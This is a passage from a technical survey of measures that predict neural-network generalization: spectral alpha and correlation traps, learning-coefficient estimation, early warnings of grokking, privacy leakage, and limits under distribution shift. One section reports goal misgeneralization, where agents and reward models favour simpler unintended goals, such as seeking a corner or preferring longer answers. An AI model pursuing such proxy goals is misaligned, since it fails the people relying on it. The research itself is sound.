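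The 150 public networks from the NeurIPS competition allowed a finer test because they included poor networks and came in groups. Within each group, networks had the same depth but different batch sizes, dropout and weight decay. Martin and Mahoney split AlphaHat into its shape (alpha) and its scale (the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue). On the 54 networks trained on SVHN, they found a Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

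The invented numbers below show how this can happen. For simplicity, every layer in a network has the same values. In theory, lower values of all three measures should go with higher accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Alpha | Log of largest eigenvalue | AlphaHat | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 80% |
| B | 7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 84% |
| C | 13 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 90% |
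| D | 13 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 94% |

Alpha correctly orders the two pairs of networks with the same depth, A and B and C and D, but gets all four pairs with different depths wrong. The largest eigenvalue correctly orders only the four pairs with different depths. AlphaHat orders all six pairs correctly.

The next table shows the actual τ between each measure and test accuracy within groups. Negative values agree with the theory.

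| Group | Alpha | Largest eigenvalue | Frobenius norm | AlphaHat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 7 layers | −0.25 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.14 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, one batch size | −0.87 | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10 layers, several batch sizes | −0.67 | 0.60 | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| SVHN, 13 layers | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.84 | −0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, average of six groups | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Alpha has the right sign in every SVHN group and, in the full results, in every CIFAR-10 group. This is good evidence that it carries information about training settings when depth is fixed. But the Frobenius norm, which is also a measure of scale, did nearly as well as alpha on SVHN, and this weakens the contrast between shape and scale. AlphaHat removed the paradox on SVHN but lost most of alpha's signal within the CIFAR-10 groups, where its τ was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five groups and 0.70, in the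 wrong direction, in the sixth.

Martin and Mahoney also proposed plain alpha as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at these same networks, so the result needed confirmation on others. Someone choosing between two downloaded models that differ in both depth and training settings could not tell from this result which measure to trust.

### Collapse of test accuracy after grokking

Researchers can also use alpha to follow a single network through training. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a small three-layer classifier on 1,000 MNIST pictures of handwritten digits for ten million steps. Each hidden layer had 200 units, and they used no weight decay. They multiplied the usual starting weights by 8. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, researchers use such large starting weights to produce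 grokking outside algorithmic tasks, so this was an artificial setting.

Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin named this late decline anti-grokking. The average alpha of the first two layers was 4.0 after 100,000 steps, 2.9 when test accuracy peaked and 1.1 at the end of training.

In 2025, Prakash and Martin wrote that alpha's fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the drop in accuracy. Their longer 2026 version reports the same alpha values but places the fall "just after" the drop. By the later account, alpha detects the collapse only after it has begun, too late to serve as a warning.

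The 2026 version therefore relies mainly on what it calls correlation traps. They are found by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues should then follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, and any far above its upper limit are traps. Even one huge weight can create a trap. In a 200 × 200 layer, that weight would need to be roughly 28 times the typical size, since its square divided by 200 must exceed 4σ². Some weights in the collapsed network were extreme, including one of −14.8 in the first layer.

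Prakash and Martin also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, again continuing far past the point where it first generalized. The table gives averages over each phase. The digit results are from a repeat of the experiment with a factor of 4 instead of 8.

| | Before grokking | Grokking | Late collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits:** test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Alpha | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
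| Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| **Modular addition:** test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| Alpha | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

In modular addition, alpha rose almost back to its pre-grokking value during the collapse. A rule that flags alphas below 2 would have missed this failure. Prakash and Martin suggest that the traps distort the power-law fit. The number of traps separated the collapse from the earlier phases in both tasks.

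They report that four rival signals failed to identify the collapse in the digit experiment:

- **Weight norm** kept rising throughout training.
- **Activation sparsity**, the share of activations below a threshold, rose both before grokking and during the collapse.
- **Absolute weight entropy**, which summarizes the spread of weight sizes, fell sharply during the collapse, although earlier work had linked a sharp fall to good generalization.
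- **Approximate local circuit complexity**, the change in the network's outputs when 10 percent of its weights are set to zero, stayed low.

The comparison may slightly underrate the weight norm. In the repeat experiment, the norm averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 during grokking and 27.6 in the collapse, so it would also have shown a large rise.

Traps can also appear with little loss of accuracy. With a small amount of weight decay, the digit network's test accuracy declined only slightly and then stayed near its peak, but the first layer still had two traps and the second had one. Without weight decay, the second layer also had one trap, and accuracy collapsed. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, accept that some traps are benign and propose identifying the harmful ones by removing a trap and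 measuring how much the network's outputs on random inputs change. They also found that traps increased as test accuracy fell in a GPT-2-style model trained to combine facts from an artificial knowledge graph.

Prakash and Martin found traps and unusually many layers with alpha below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these features may harm performance unpredictably, but they don't connect them to any measured failure. In the controlled experiments, ordinary held-out data revealed the collapse, so the traps would be most useful to someone without such data.

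### Replacing layers and fixing alpha

Martin co-wrote all three studies of anti-grokking, which use his software. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), who did not develop the theory or the software, ran a more independent test in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 digit classifiers with five hidden layers, which averaged 96.8 percent test accuracy. Each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, as the theory predicts for good networks.

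They then replaced one layer at a time, either with its own starting weights or with new random weights. Restoring the starting weights of the third, fourth or fifth layer reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, but often raised that layer's alpha far above 6. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to about 10 percent, which is chance level. Yet alpha had a similar distribution in both cases, and its average τ with accuracy was −0.035.

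Larger pretrained models gave similar results when random weights replaced single layers. The average τ was 0.004 for a ResNet and −0.022 for a vision transformer on ImageNet, and −0.025 and −0.089 for two sizes of GPT-2. Many of the ResNet's randomized layers had alphas in the recommended range even though the network's accuracy was close to chance. The vision transformer often kept most of its accuracy when a layer's alpha was far outside the range.

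A defender of alpha could reply that a layer with its starting weights is untrained, so its alpha should be high. Ordinary training also doesn't produce networks with one layer swapped out. Like the length of w in a support vector machine, alpha might be informative only among networks that come from the usual training process.

Two experiments weaken this defence, at least for the claim that a good alpha is necessary. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained digit classifiers while holding every layer's alpha between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20. All three groups reached similar accuracy. The group with the highest alphas averaged 90.2 percent, less than ordinary training achieves, probably because fixing the eigenvalues restricts what a network can learn. In the other experiment, they varied alpha at the start of training. Networks that started above 6 still learned to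 generalize, and some finished outside the recommended range. The final alpha also correlated with the starting one, so common ways of setting starting weights may partly explain why good networks often end up between 2 and 6.

Alpha is also limited because it depends only on how much a layer stretches its inputs, not on the directions in which it stretches them (the layer's singular vectors). Replacing these directions with random ones in every layer would ruin the network without changing any alpha, so an acceptable alpha can't show that a network of unknown origin works. Some measures for fine-tuned language models do use singular vectors.

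### Privacy leakage

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) tests spectral measures on another kind of failure, privacy leakage. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a network's training data, which can reveal, for example, that a person was in a medical dataset. The strongest attacks require training many comparison networks (64 in this study), so a warning from the weights that takes little compute would be valuable.

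Preen and Smith trained 44 networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset. They measured the attack's overall success and the share of training records it identified while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 other records. The table gives Spearman correlations, where a positive value means that leakage tends to rise with the measure.

| Measure | Overall, CIFAR-10 | Overall, Volkert | Few false alarms, CIFAR-10 | Few false alarms, Volkert |
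|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

Stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm) tracked overall leakage better than the generalization gap did, but Preen and Smith think it mostly reflected the size of the networks. Alpha's relationship with overall leakage was inconsistent, but when leakage was measured at a low false-alarm rate, lower alphas went with more leakage on both datasets. Alpha also correctly ranked a random pair of one high-risk and one low-risk network about 75 percent of the time on each dataset, while the generalization gap did so 47 percent of the time on one dataset and 79 percent on the other.

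Preen and Smith did not test their fitted predictors on held-out networks or apply predictors fitted on one dataset to the other. They thank Martin for discussions, but neither developed the theory. Stable rank also rose with test accuracy, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57, so the networks that generalized best tended to leak the most about their training data.

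## The learning coefficient and other signals tracked during training

The learning coefficient has a rigorous link to error on new data, which spectral measures still lack. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different sets of weights can give the same function. However, the coefficient is hard to estimate, and the theory covers only new data from the training distribution.

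### The volume of low-loss weights

Consider all the weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The loss here is an average over the whole training distribution, not just the training set. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many of the weights near the best ones do almost as well.

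The table gives four simple losses. Each weight lies between −1 and 1, and the lowest possible loss is zero.

| Loss | Region with loss below ε | λ | Share of all weights when ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2√ε | 1/2 | 1% |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10% |
| w₁² × w₂² | Cross of area 4√ε × (1 − ½ ln ε) | 1/2 | 5.6% |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of area πε | 1 | 0.008% |

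The product has two weights but the same coefficient as w² alone. It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the low-loss region runs along both axes. The sum is zero at only one point. (The product also has m = 2, which adds the logarithm but does not change the exponent.)

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the general rule. In suitable coordinates, the loss is a product of powers, u₁^k₁ × u₂^k₂ × …, and the change of coordinates stretches volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁ × u₂^h₂ × …. The coefficient is then the smallest (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. The first three losses in the table are already products of powers, so every h is 0 and the rule gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. Suitable coordinates always exist for smooth enough losses, but finding them is usually impractical.

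In what statisticians call regular models, the loss has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction from it, and λ is half the number of weights. Neural networks are not regular, and their coefficients can be much smaller. For example, the two-weight ReLU network with loss (uv − 1)² has λ = 1/2 instead of 1. Rescaling the network's layers can change its sharpness but does not change λ.

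### Watanabe's result and its conditions

The main theorem is about Bayesian prediction. Instead of using one trained network, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving each a share that depends on how well it fits the training data and on a prior distribution. Watanabe showed that with n training examples,

expected error on new data ≈ lowest achievable error + λ/n.

Error here means cross-entropy, not the share of wrong answers. A regular model with 1,000 weights has λ = 500, so with 10,000 examples its expected error is 0.05 above the minimum. A singular model with the same number of weights but λ = 50 would have an expected error only 0.005 above the minimum.

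The result depends on several conditions:

- The training examples and the new examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The number of examples is large, while the model stays fixed.
- The prior gives some probability to the best weights, and the loss is smooth around them.
- The model has "relatively finite variance". Roughly, if some weights are only slightly worse than the best ones on average, their disadvantage cannot vary wildly from example to example.

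Takio and Suzuki (2025) explain in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* that the last condition holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly. A large network may have more weights than training examples, so the second condition is doubtful in practice. Ordinary training also produces one set of weights rather than a Bayesian average. Some theorists treat noisy gradient descent as an approximation to Bayesian sampling, but nobody has worked out the full connection.

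The λ in this theorem belongs to the whole model, because it is the smallest value found near any of the best weights. Describing one trained network requires a local version. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Lau, Furman and colleagues, defines the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the exponent obtained by counting only the low-loss weights in a small ball around the trained weights. The trained weights must have the lowest loss in that ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that someone has to choose the ball's radius.

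### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead take a random walk around the trained weights and record how much the loss rises. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute the training loss L(w\*) at the trained weights w\*.
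2. Take many small steps away from w\*. Each step changes the weights by (s/2) × [−nβ × gradient + γ(w\* − w)] plus random noise with variance s. The gradient, computed on a random batch of training examples, pushes the weights downhill. The γ term pulls them back towards w\*.
3. Average the training loss over the walk and subtract L(w\*).
4. Multiply the result by nβ.

The original choice for β is 1/log n. With 10,000 training examples, nβ is 10,000/9.21, or about 1,086. If the loss is 0.10 at the trained weights and averages 0.15 during the walk, the estimated LLC is 1,086 × 0.05, or about 54.

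A single weight with loss w² shows why this works. Without the γ term, a long walk visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, the correct coefficient. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the same calculation gives 1/4. The walk then goes further from the minimum, but the loss rises less on average.

Average-case sharpness uses noise of a fixed size in every direction, whereas this walk can go further in flat directions than in steep ones.

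The user must choose β, γ, the step size, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of separate walks. In theory, β can be any constant multiple of 1/log n. Chen and Murfet report that the sampler often behaves better with values other than the original. If the trained weights are not at a minimum, the walk can find lower losses, which can make the estimate negative.

### How accurate the estimates are

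It is hard to check the estimates because the true coefficient of a realistic network is unknown. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that computes it exactly for models with two weights. They tested the sampler on small networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and raise each layer's outputs to a fixed power. These are the results when the power is 2:

| Layers | Exact coefficient | Estimate | Relative error |
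|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

They also tried powers of 3 and 4. The sampler underestimated the coefficient every time it returned an estimate, and it became numerically unstable on the three largest networks, where the exact algorithm also did not finish within an hour. The estimates were much better for ranking the networks. Among the nine networks with two or more layers that have both an exact value and an estimate, the estimates ordered 33 of the 36 pairs correctly.

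This test was hard in one respect, because Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout and the sampler is known to be sensitive to them. But someone with a large network has no exact answer to tune the settings against, and no theorem guarantees that the walk has run long enough.

Statisticians have other estimators of the learning coefficient for small models. One by Watanabe compares the average loss at two values of β, and the result depends heavily on which two. A later one by Imai uses the variance of the loss and gives unstable estimates. Takio and Suzuki propose a third, based on how well the Bayesian average fits the training data. In their simulations with normal distributions and mixtures of Poisson distributions, it had less bias and less variance than the other two.

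Chen and Murfet identify a different limitation. They break the patterns in text, such as which words tend to follow which, into components called modes and rank them by strength. They prove that, under certain assumptions, LLC estimates are insensitive to modes weaker than some threshold, so the estimate describes a simplified version of the training data. This helps explain why sampling works even on networks that have not reached an exact minimum. But a pattern that is rare in training could be common in deployment, and the estimate might not reflect how the network handles it.

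### When the coefficient should fall, and when it should rise

A formula of Watanabe's gives the direction in which the coefficient should change during learning. For the region around a set of weights w, the free energy is approximately

F = n × L(w) + λ × log n,

where n is again the number of training examples. Bayesian inference favours the region with the lowest F. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, it favours the one with the lower λ. If the more complex solution fits better, it takes over once n is large enough. The coefficient should therefore fall when a network moves between solutions that fit equally well, and rise when it learns something new that reduces the training loss.

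Grokking is an example of the first case, since the network has already fitted the training data when test accuracy rises. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy barely changed. The researchers interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler generalizing one.

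Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the coefficients of the two solutions, but these support the account less well than the measured curves do. With 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the memorizing solution gives a value between about 2,800 and 27,100. The formula for the generalizing solution gives about 80,900, which is higher, although under the account it should be lower. The two values are not directly comparable, because the formula for the memorizing solution treats one layer as fixed and so leaves out its weights. They also describe the value for the generalizing solution as a reference that trained networks may fall below.

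The final LLC grew in proportion to hidden-layer width, although networks of every width learned to generalize. An LLC typical of a generalizing network at one width could therefore belong to a memorizing network at another.

This experiment also leaves unclear how much the LLC adds to simpler measures. The trace of the Hessian followed almost the same path through the grokking transition and also peaked before it. The two diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise. Someone watching a single run would also have to recognize the peak of either curve without knowing what came next.

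In language models, the LLC tends to rise, whereas it falls when a network groks. Hoogland and colleagues tracked it while training small transformers on text. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the LLC curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities and helped to show when certain circuits started to form. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, cite the same work as evidence that the LLC rises during transitions between stages of training. A better language model can thus have a higher LLC than an earlier version of itself. Interpreting a change in the LLC requires knowing whether the training loss changed too.

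### Simple policies with high regret

Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the highest achievable average reward minus the agent's own. They prove a version of the free-energy formula for this setting under conditions that hold, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. The theory predicts that agents will start with simple, high-regret policies and move in sudden steps to complex, low-regret ones.

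They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is in a random place. With the settings they studied most closely, the agent typically went through three phases:

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
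| 2 | Goes to the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 (85) |

On average over 25 training runs, regret fell sharply and the LLC jumped at each transition. During the third phase, the LLC gradually declined, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for these runs because they produced both transitions in the largest share of runs. With some other settings, the agent skipped the second phase.

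A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest LLC would get an agent that ignores the cheese. In this experiment the mistake would be obvious, because the agent's reward would be low. It would be less obvious if the cheese were almost always in the corner during training. The free-energy formula favours a simpler policy with higher regret as long as

difference in λ > (n / log n) × difference in regret.

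Suppose the corner-seeking policy's coefficient is lower by 200 and its regret is higher by 0.01. Bayesian inference would favor that policy until n reached about 250,000 episodes. If the cheese were in the corner in every training episode, the two policies would have the same regret, and Bayesian inference would favor the corner-seeking policy however much training data there was. In an earlier study with a similar grid, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained that way learn to seek the corner.

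A low coefficient can therefore be a sign of goal misgeneralization, if the unintended goal is simpler than the intended one. Elliott and colleagues make a similar argument about reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to train language models. A rule such as "longer answers are better" may be simpler than an accurate idea of quality and fit the preference data almost as well. The argument about reward models is an extrapolation from the theory and a small gridworld, and real training may not follow Bayesian preferences closely.

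### The gap between the theorem and shifted data

The same problem arises with the star-and-moon classifiers. If the location rule has a lower coefficient than the shape rule, Watanabe's theorem gives a reason to expect the location rule to do well on new pictures from the same source, but no reason to expect the same on pictures where the objects are in different places.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that extending Watanabe's results beyond independent, identically distributed data is an open research direction. Elliott and colleagues relax part of the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed by letting the training episodes come from different policies, but they still measure regret on one fixed mix of levels. They also point out that one can estimate an agent's LLC on a mix other than its training mix. This lets researchers compare agents trained on different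 mixes, but it doesn't show whether the LLC predicts how well an agent will do on a new mix.

A direct test of whether the LLC predicts OOD error would be to estimate it for networks with the same training loss and check whether the estimates rank the networks by their error on shifted data. Neither the grokking study nor the gridworld study makes this comparison in its main experiments. Their results support using the LLC to detect changes during training, which is different from predicting OOD error.

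### Curvature as an early warning of grokking

Two other signals from 2026 are meant to give advance notice of grokking. The first, the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, the network is trained for one gradient step on each of two batches of examples, A and B, once with A first and once with B first. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the lengths of the steps on A and B from the starting weights.

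For example, suppose a model has one weight, w = 1, with a gradient of 2w on batch A and w − 3 on batch B. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A then B moves w to 0.8 and then 1.02, while B then A moves it to 1.2 and then 0.96. The end points are 0.06 apart and each first step has length 0.2, so the defect is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. If the gradients did not change with w, the order would not matter and the defect would be zero. A large defect is thus a sign of curvature, and computing it does not require the Hessian.

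Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tracked the defect in small transformers trained on six operations modulo 97. Four of the operations grokked, typically after 1,900 to 3,400 steps, and the defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps earlier. Most of the weights' movement during training was along a single direction, and the curvature was almost entirely at right angles to the main directions of movement. (That is partly because a network with 290,000 weights has so many other directions.)

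The defect also rose 30- to 50-fold for the two operations that never grokked, although it rose more in the networks that grokked. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum of 20. A 30-fold rise meets the first condition, so only the second could prevent false alarms in these runs.

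*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings outputs the nesting depth of each parenthesis in a string. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. The alarm went off before grokking in 11 of them and never went off in the other. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked. The detailed results list an alarm before grokking in all 15, although the summary counts only 14. The Dyck alarms came 200 to 65,000 steps before grokking.

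Interventions suggest that the curvature plays some part in grokking. Xu delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task by suppressing the part of each gradient outside the main directions of movement. Increasing the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic but made grokking up to 50 percent faster on Dyck. On SCAN, a mild increase helped, but a strong one prevented grokking within the training budget.

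Xu also reports that the lead time follows a power law in the grokking time. Across 43 modular-arithmetic runs with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 300, the exponent was 1.27, with an R² of 0.97. The exponents for SCAN and Dyck were 1.18 and 1.13. All three are above 1, so the lead is a larger fraction of the grokking time in slower runs.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead time is the grokking time minus the alarm time. Suppose an alarm went off at step 1,000 in every network, and three networks grokked at steps 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The lead times would be 1,000, 9,000 and 99,000 steps, and a power law relating lead time to grokking time would fit with an exponent of 1.17 and an R² of 0.99. In the SCAN runs, alarm times ranged only from step 700 to step 3,000, while grokking times ranged from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Two runs with the same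 learning rate both had alarms at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. The alarm therefore gives little indication of how soon grokking will follow.

### The distance between classes as an early warning

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) instead measures the network's representations, using the inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR). This is the average squared distance between the centres of the classes, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. If two classes have centres 6 apart and the second average is 4, the ratio is 36/4 = 9. The ratio resembles the cluster index from the 2020 competition, except that higher values mean better separation and the examples are held out from training. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

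Golwala compared this alarm with two others, one based on a fall in the weight norm and the other on a fall in a running average of the gradients. The tasks were arithmetic modulo 97 and combining permutations of five objects. Numbers in the table are positive if the alarm came before grokking and negative if it came after.

| Task | Grokking step | ILDR | Weight norm | Gradient average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
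| Multiplication (mean of 8 seeds) | 5,100 | +950 | −450 | −1,862 |
| Division | 9,100 | +2,900 | −700 | −800 |
| Permutations | 20,200 | +14,800 | +12,600 | +12,500 |
| Multiplication, 20% of pairs in training | 15,800 | +3,400 | −1,100 | no alarm listed |
| Multiplication, 40% of pairs in training | 3,000 | −500 | −800 | −700 |
| Multiplication, 50% of pairs in training | 3,100 | 0 | −2,300 | 0 |

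The first row is the best evidence; the other rows are single runs. In the first row, the ILDR alarm came first with every seed, by 500 to 1,300 steps, and the weight-norm alarm always came too late. On permutations, all three alarms came early, so most of the long lead there is not specific to ILDR.

The lead disappeared with more training data. Golwala attributes this to the classes separating and accuracy rising at nearly the same time when data are plentiful. The alarm rule may also be partly responsible, because it needs a baseline from step 3,000 and so could not have given advance warning of grokking at that step.

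A network may still not be ready to use 200 steps after the alarm. In a separate test with five seeds, Golwala measured validation accuracy at that point and found 99 percent in one run, between 31 and 37 percent in three, and 7 percent in the last. When Golwala cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value at the alarm, two of three networks failed to grok within 20,000 steps. Every run without such an intervention grokked, so the experiments can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

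ILDR also requires labelled held-out examples, which are enough to measure accuracy directly, but it could help developers decide earlier whether to continue training. The commutator defect needs only training data, so it could be more useful when held-out labels aren't available.

Both alarms predict that a network now failing to generalize will later succeed. Using them to predict failure would mean treating the absence of an alarm as a warning, which can be wrong, as the SCAN run that grokked without an alarm shows. A deployment decision is closer to the reverse problem of predicting whether a network that works now will get worse. Xu's modular-arithmetic runs could not test this because training stopped soon after a network generalized, long before any late collapse like anti-grokking could appear.

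## Why a measure that works in one setting fails in another

Every kind of measure described so far has predicted generalization in some experiments, but in others it has failed or predicted the opposite of what happened. Some of these failures come from flaws in a particular measure, which a better measure could avoid. Others have causes that would affect any measure computed from a network and its training data.

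### One network, many error rates

The star-and-moon network that relies on location has fixed weights and training pictures, so its path norm and sharpness are fixed too. But it does no better than chance on pictures with objects in random places, so if these make up a share r of the deployment pictures, its error rate is r/2. Anyone who forecasts an error rate of 10 percent from the weights and training data has in effect assumed that r is 0.2.

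Which network generalizes better also depends on the shift. The shape network does better when the objects move around, but the location network does better if a faulty lens blurs the objects' outlines beyond recognition while they stay in their usual corners. No measure computed before deployment can rank the two networks correctly in both cases. Every forecast therefore depends on an assumption about which kinds of shift will occur, even if nobody states it.

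Unlabelled deployment inputs narrow the possibilities, but not to one. The earlier example of large, star-like objects shows how far apart the remaining error rates can be. Suppose half the training pictures show stars, and 90 percent of stars but only 30 percent of moons look large. A network that calls large objects stars and small ones moons is wrong 20 percent of the time. In deployment, the share of large objects rises from 60 to 78 percent. There are two simple explanations:

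| What changed | What stayed the same | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stars now make up 80% of pictures | How often stars and moons look large | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% |
| The mix of large and small objects | How often a large or small object is a star | 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22% |

Garg and colleagues prove for a similar example that no method can estimate the error correctly under both explanations.

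*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) states that bounding error under shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions" and offers a bound that depends on one stated assumption. The method looks for a simple second classifier that agrees with the network on the training distribution but disagrees with it on deployment inputs. It then adds the difference between the two disagreement rates to the network's error rate on the training distribution. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, an allowance for sampling error adds another 3.4 percentage points at 99 percent confidence. The bound assumes, roughly, that some simple function of the network's features gives the correct labels in deployment. That assumption could easily fail for the location network if its features don't encode shape.

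A good record on earlier shifts doesn't remove the need for an assumption either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show why in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them produce each possible output for the input 0. For example, the function x gives 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, gives 9. Most people prefer the first function, but the three observations don't justify that preference.

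The same counting argument applies to a series of problems, because every possible next problem is consistent with the earlier ones, even if those have been completely solved. So if a measure ranked networks correctly under ten past shifts, that is evidence about how it will do under an eleventh only if the shifts have something in common. This assumption is often reasonable, for instance when all the shifts are kinds of camera blur, but it is an assumption about the world rather than the network.

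### A limit that applies without any shift

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove a related limit for new data from the training distribution. An overparameterized network could fit the training examples in many ways that disagree on other inputs. They show that in this setting, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned network can be close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution.

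The proof compares two algorithms that an estimator of the error cannot distinguish. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures and two classes, and the network can produce every possible labelling.

1. Pick one labelling at random to be the correct one, and draw 500 training examples from it.
2. Algorithm A happens to favour the correct labelling and outputs it. Its error is 0.
3. Algorithm B outputs a random labelling that fits the training examples. At least half the pictures are not in the training set, and B gets about half of those wrong, so its error is about 25 percent or more.
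4. Given the training examples, every labelling that fits them is equally likely to be the correct one. A's output is therefore distributed exactly like B's. The estimator receives the same inputs with the same probabilities in both cases, so its answers have the same probabilities too.
5. An answer within 12.5 points of A's error must be below 12.5 percent, and an answer within 12.5 points of B's must be above about 12.5 percent. An estimator that is usually right about A is therefore usually wrong about B.

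A network whose built-in biases happen to suit the data is much like Algorithm A, even though Algorithm A seems unfair because nobody knows the correct labelling in advance.

Gastpar and colleagues give a simpler example for margins. Points are spread evenly over a sphere, a flat boundary divides them into two classes, and an algorithm happens to favour exactly that boundary. Some training points will lie very close to it, so the smallest margin is near zero and a margin bound predicts a large error, even though the actual error is zero. They think the theorem also covers bounds that use norms, sharpness, or PAC-Bayes with a fixed prior, though they acknowledge that other researchers may disagree. It does not cover validation sets, which contain extra data.

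An estimator that also takes the training algorithm into account could distinguish A from B, but it faces a trade-off. Suppose each input is three bits, and the label is either one of the bits or the parity of several. The training examples are 110, with label 1, and 001, with label 0. Two rules fit: "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit". If the algorithm is biased toward rules that ignore the first bit, it will select "copy the second bit". Its error is 0 if the label is actually the second bit and 50 percent if it is the first. The algorithm and the training set are the same in both cases, so the estimator can't use them to determine which error is correct.

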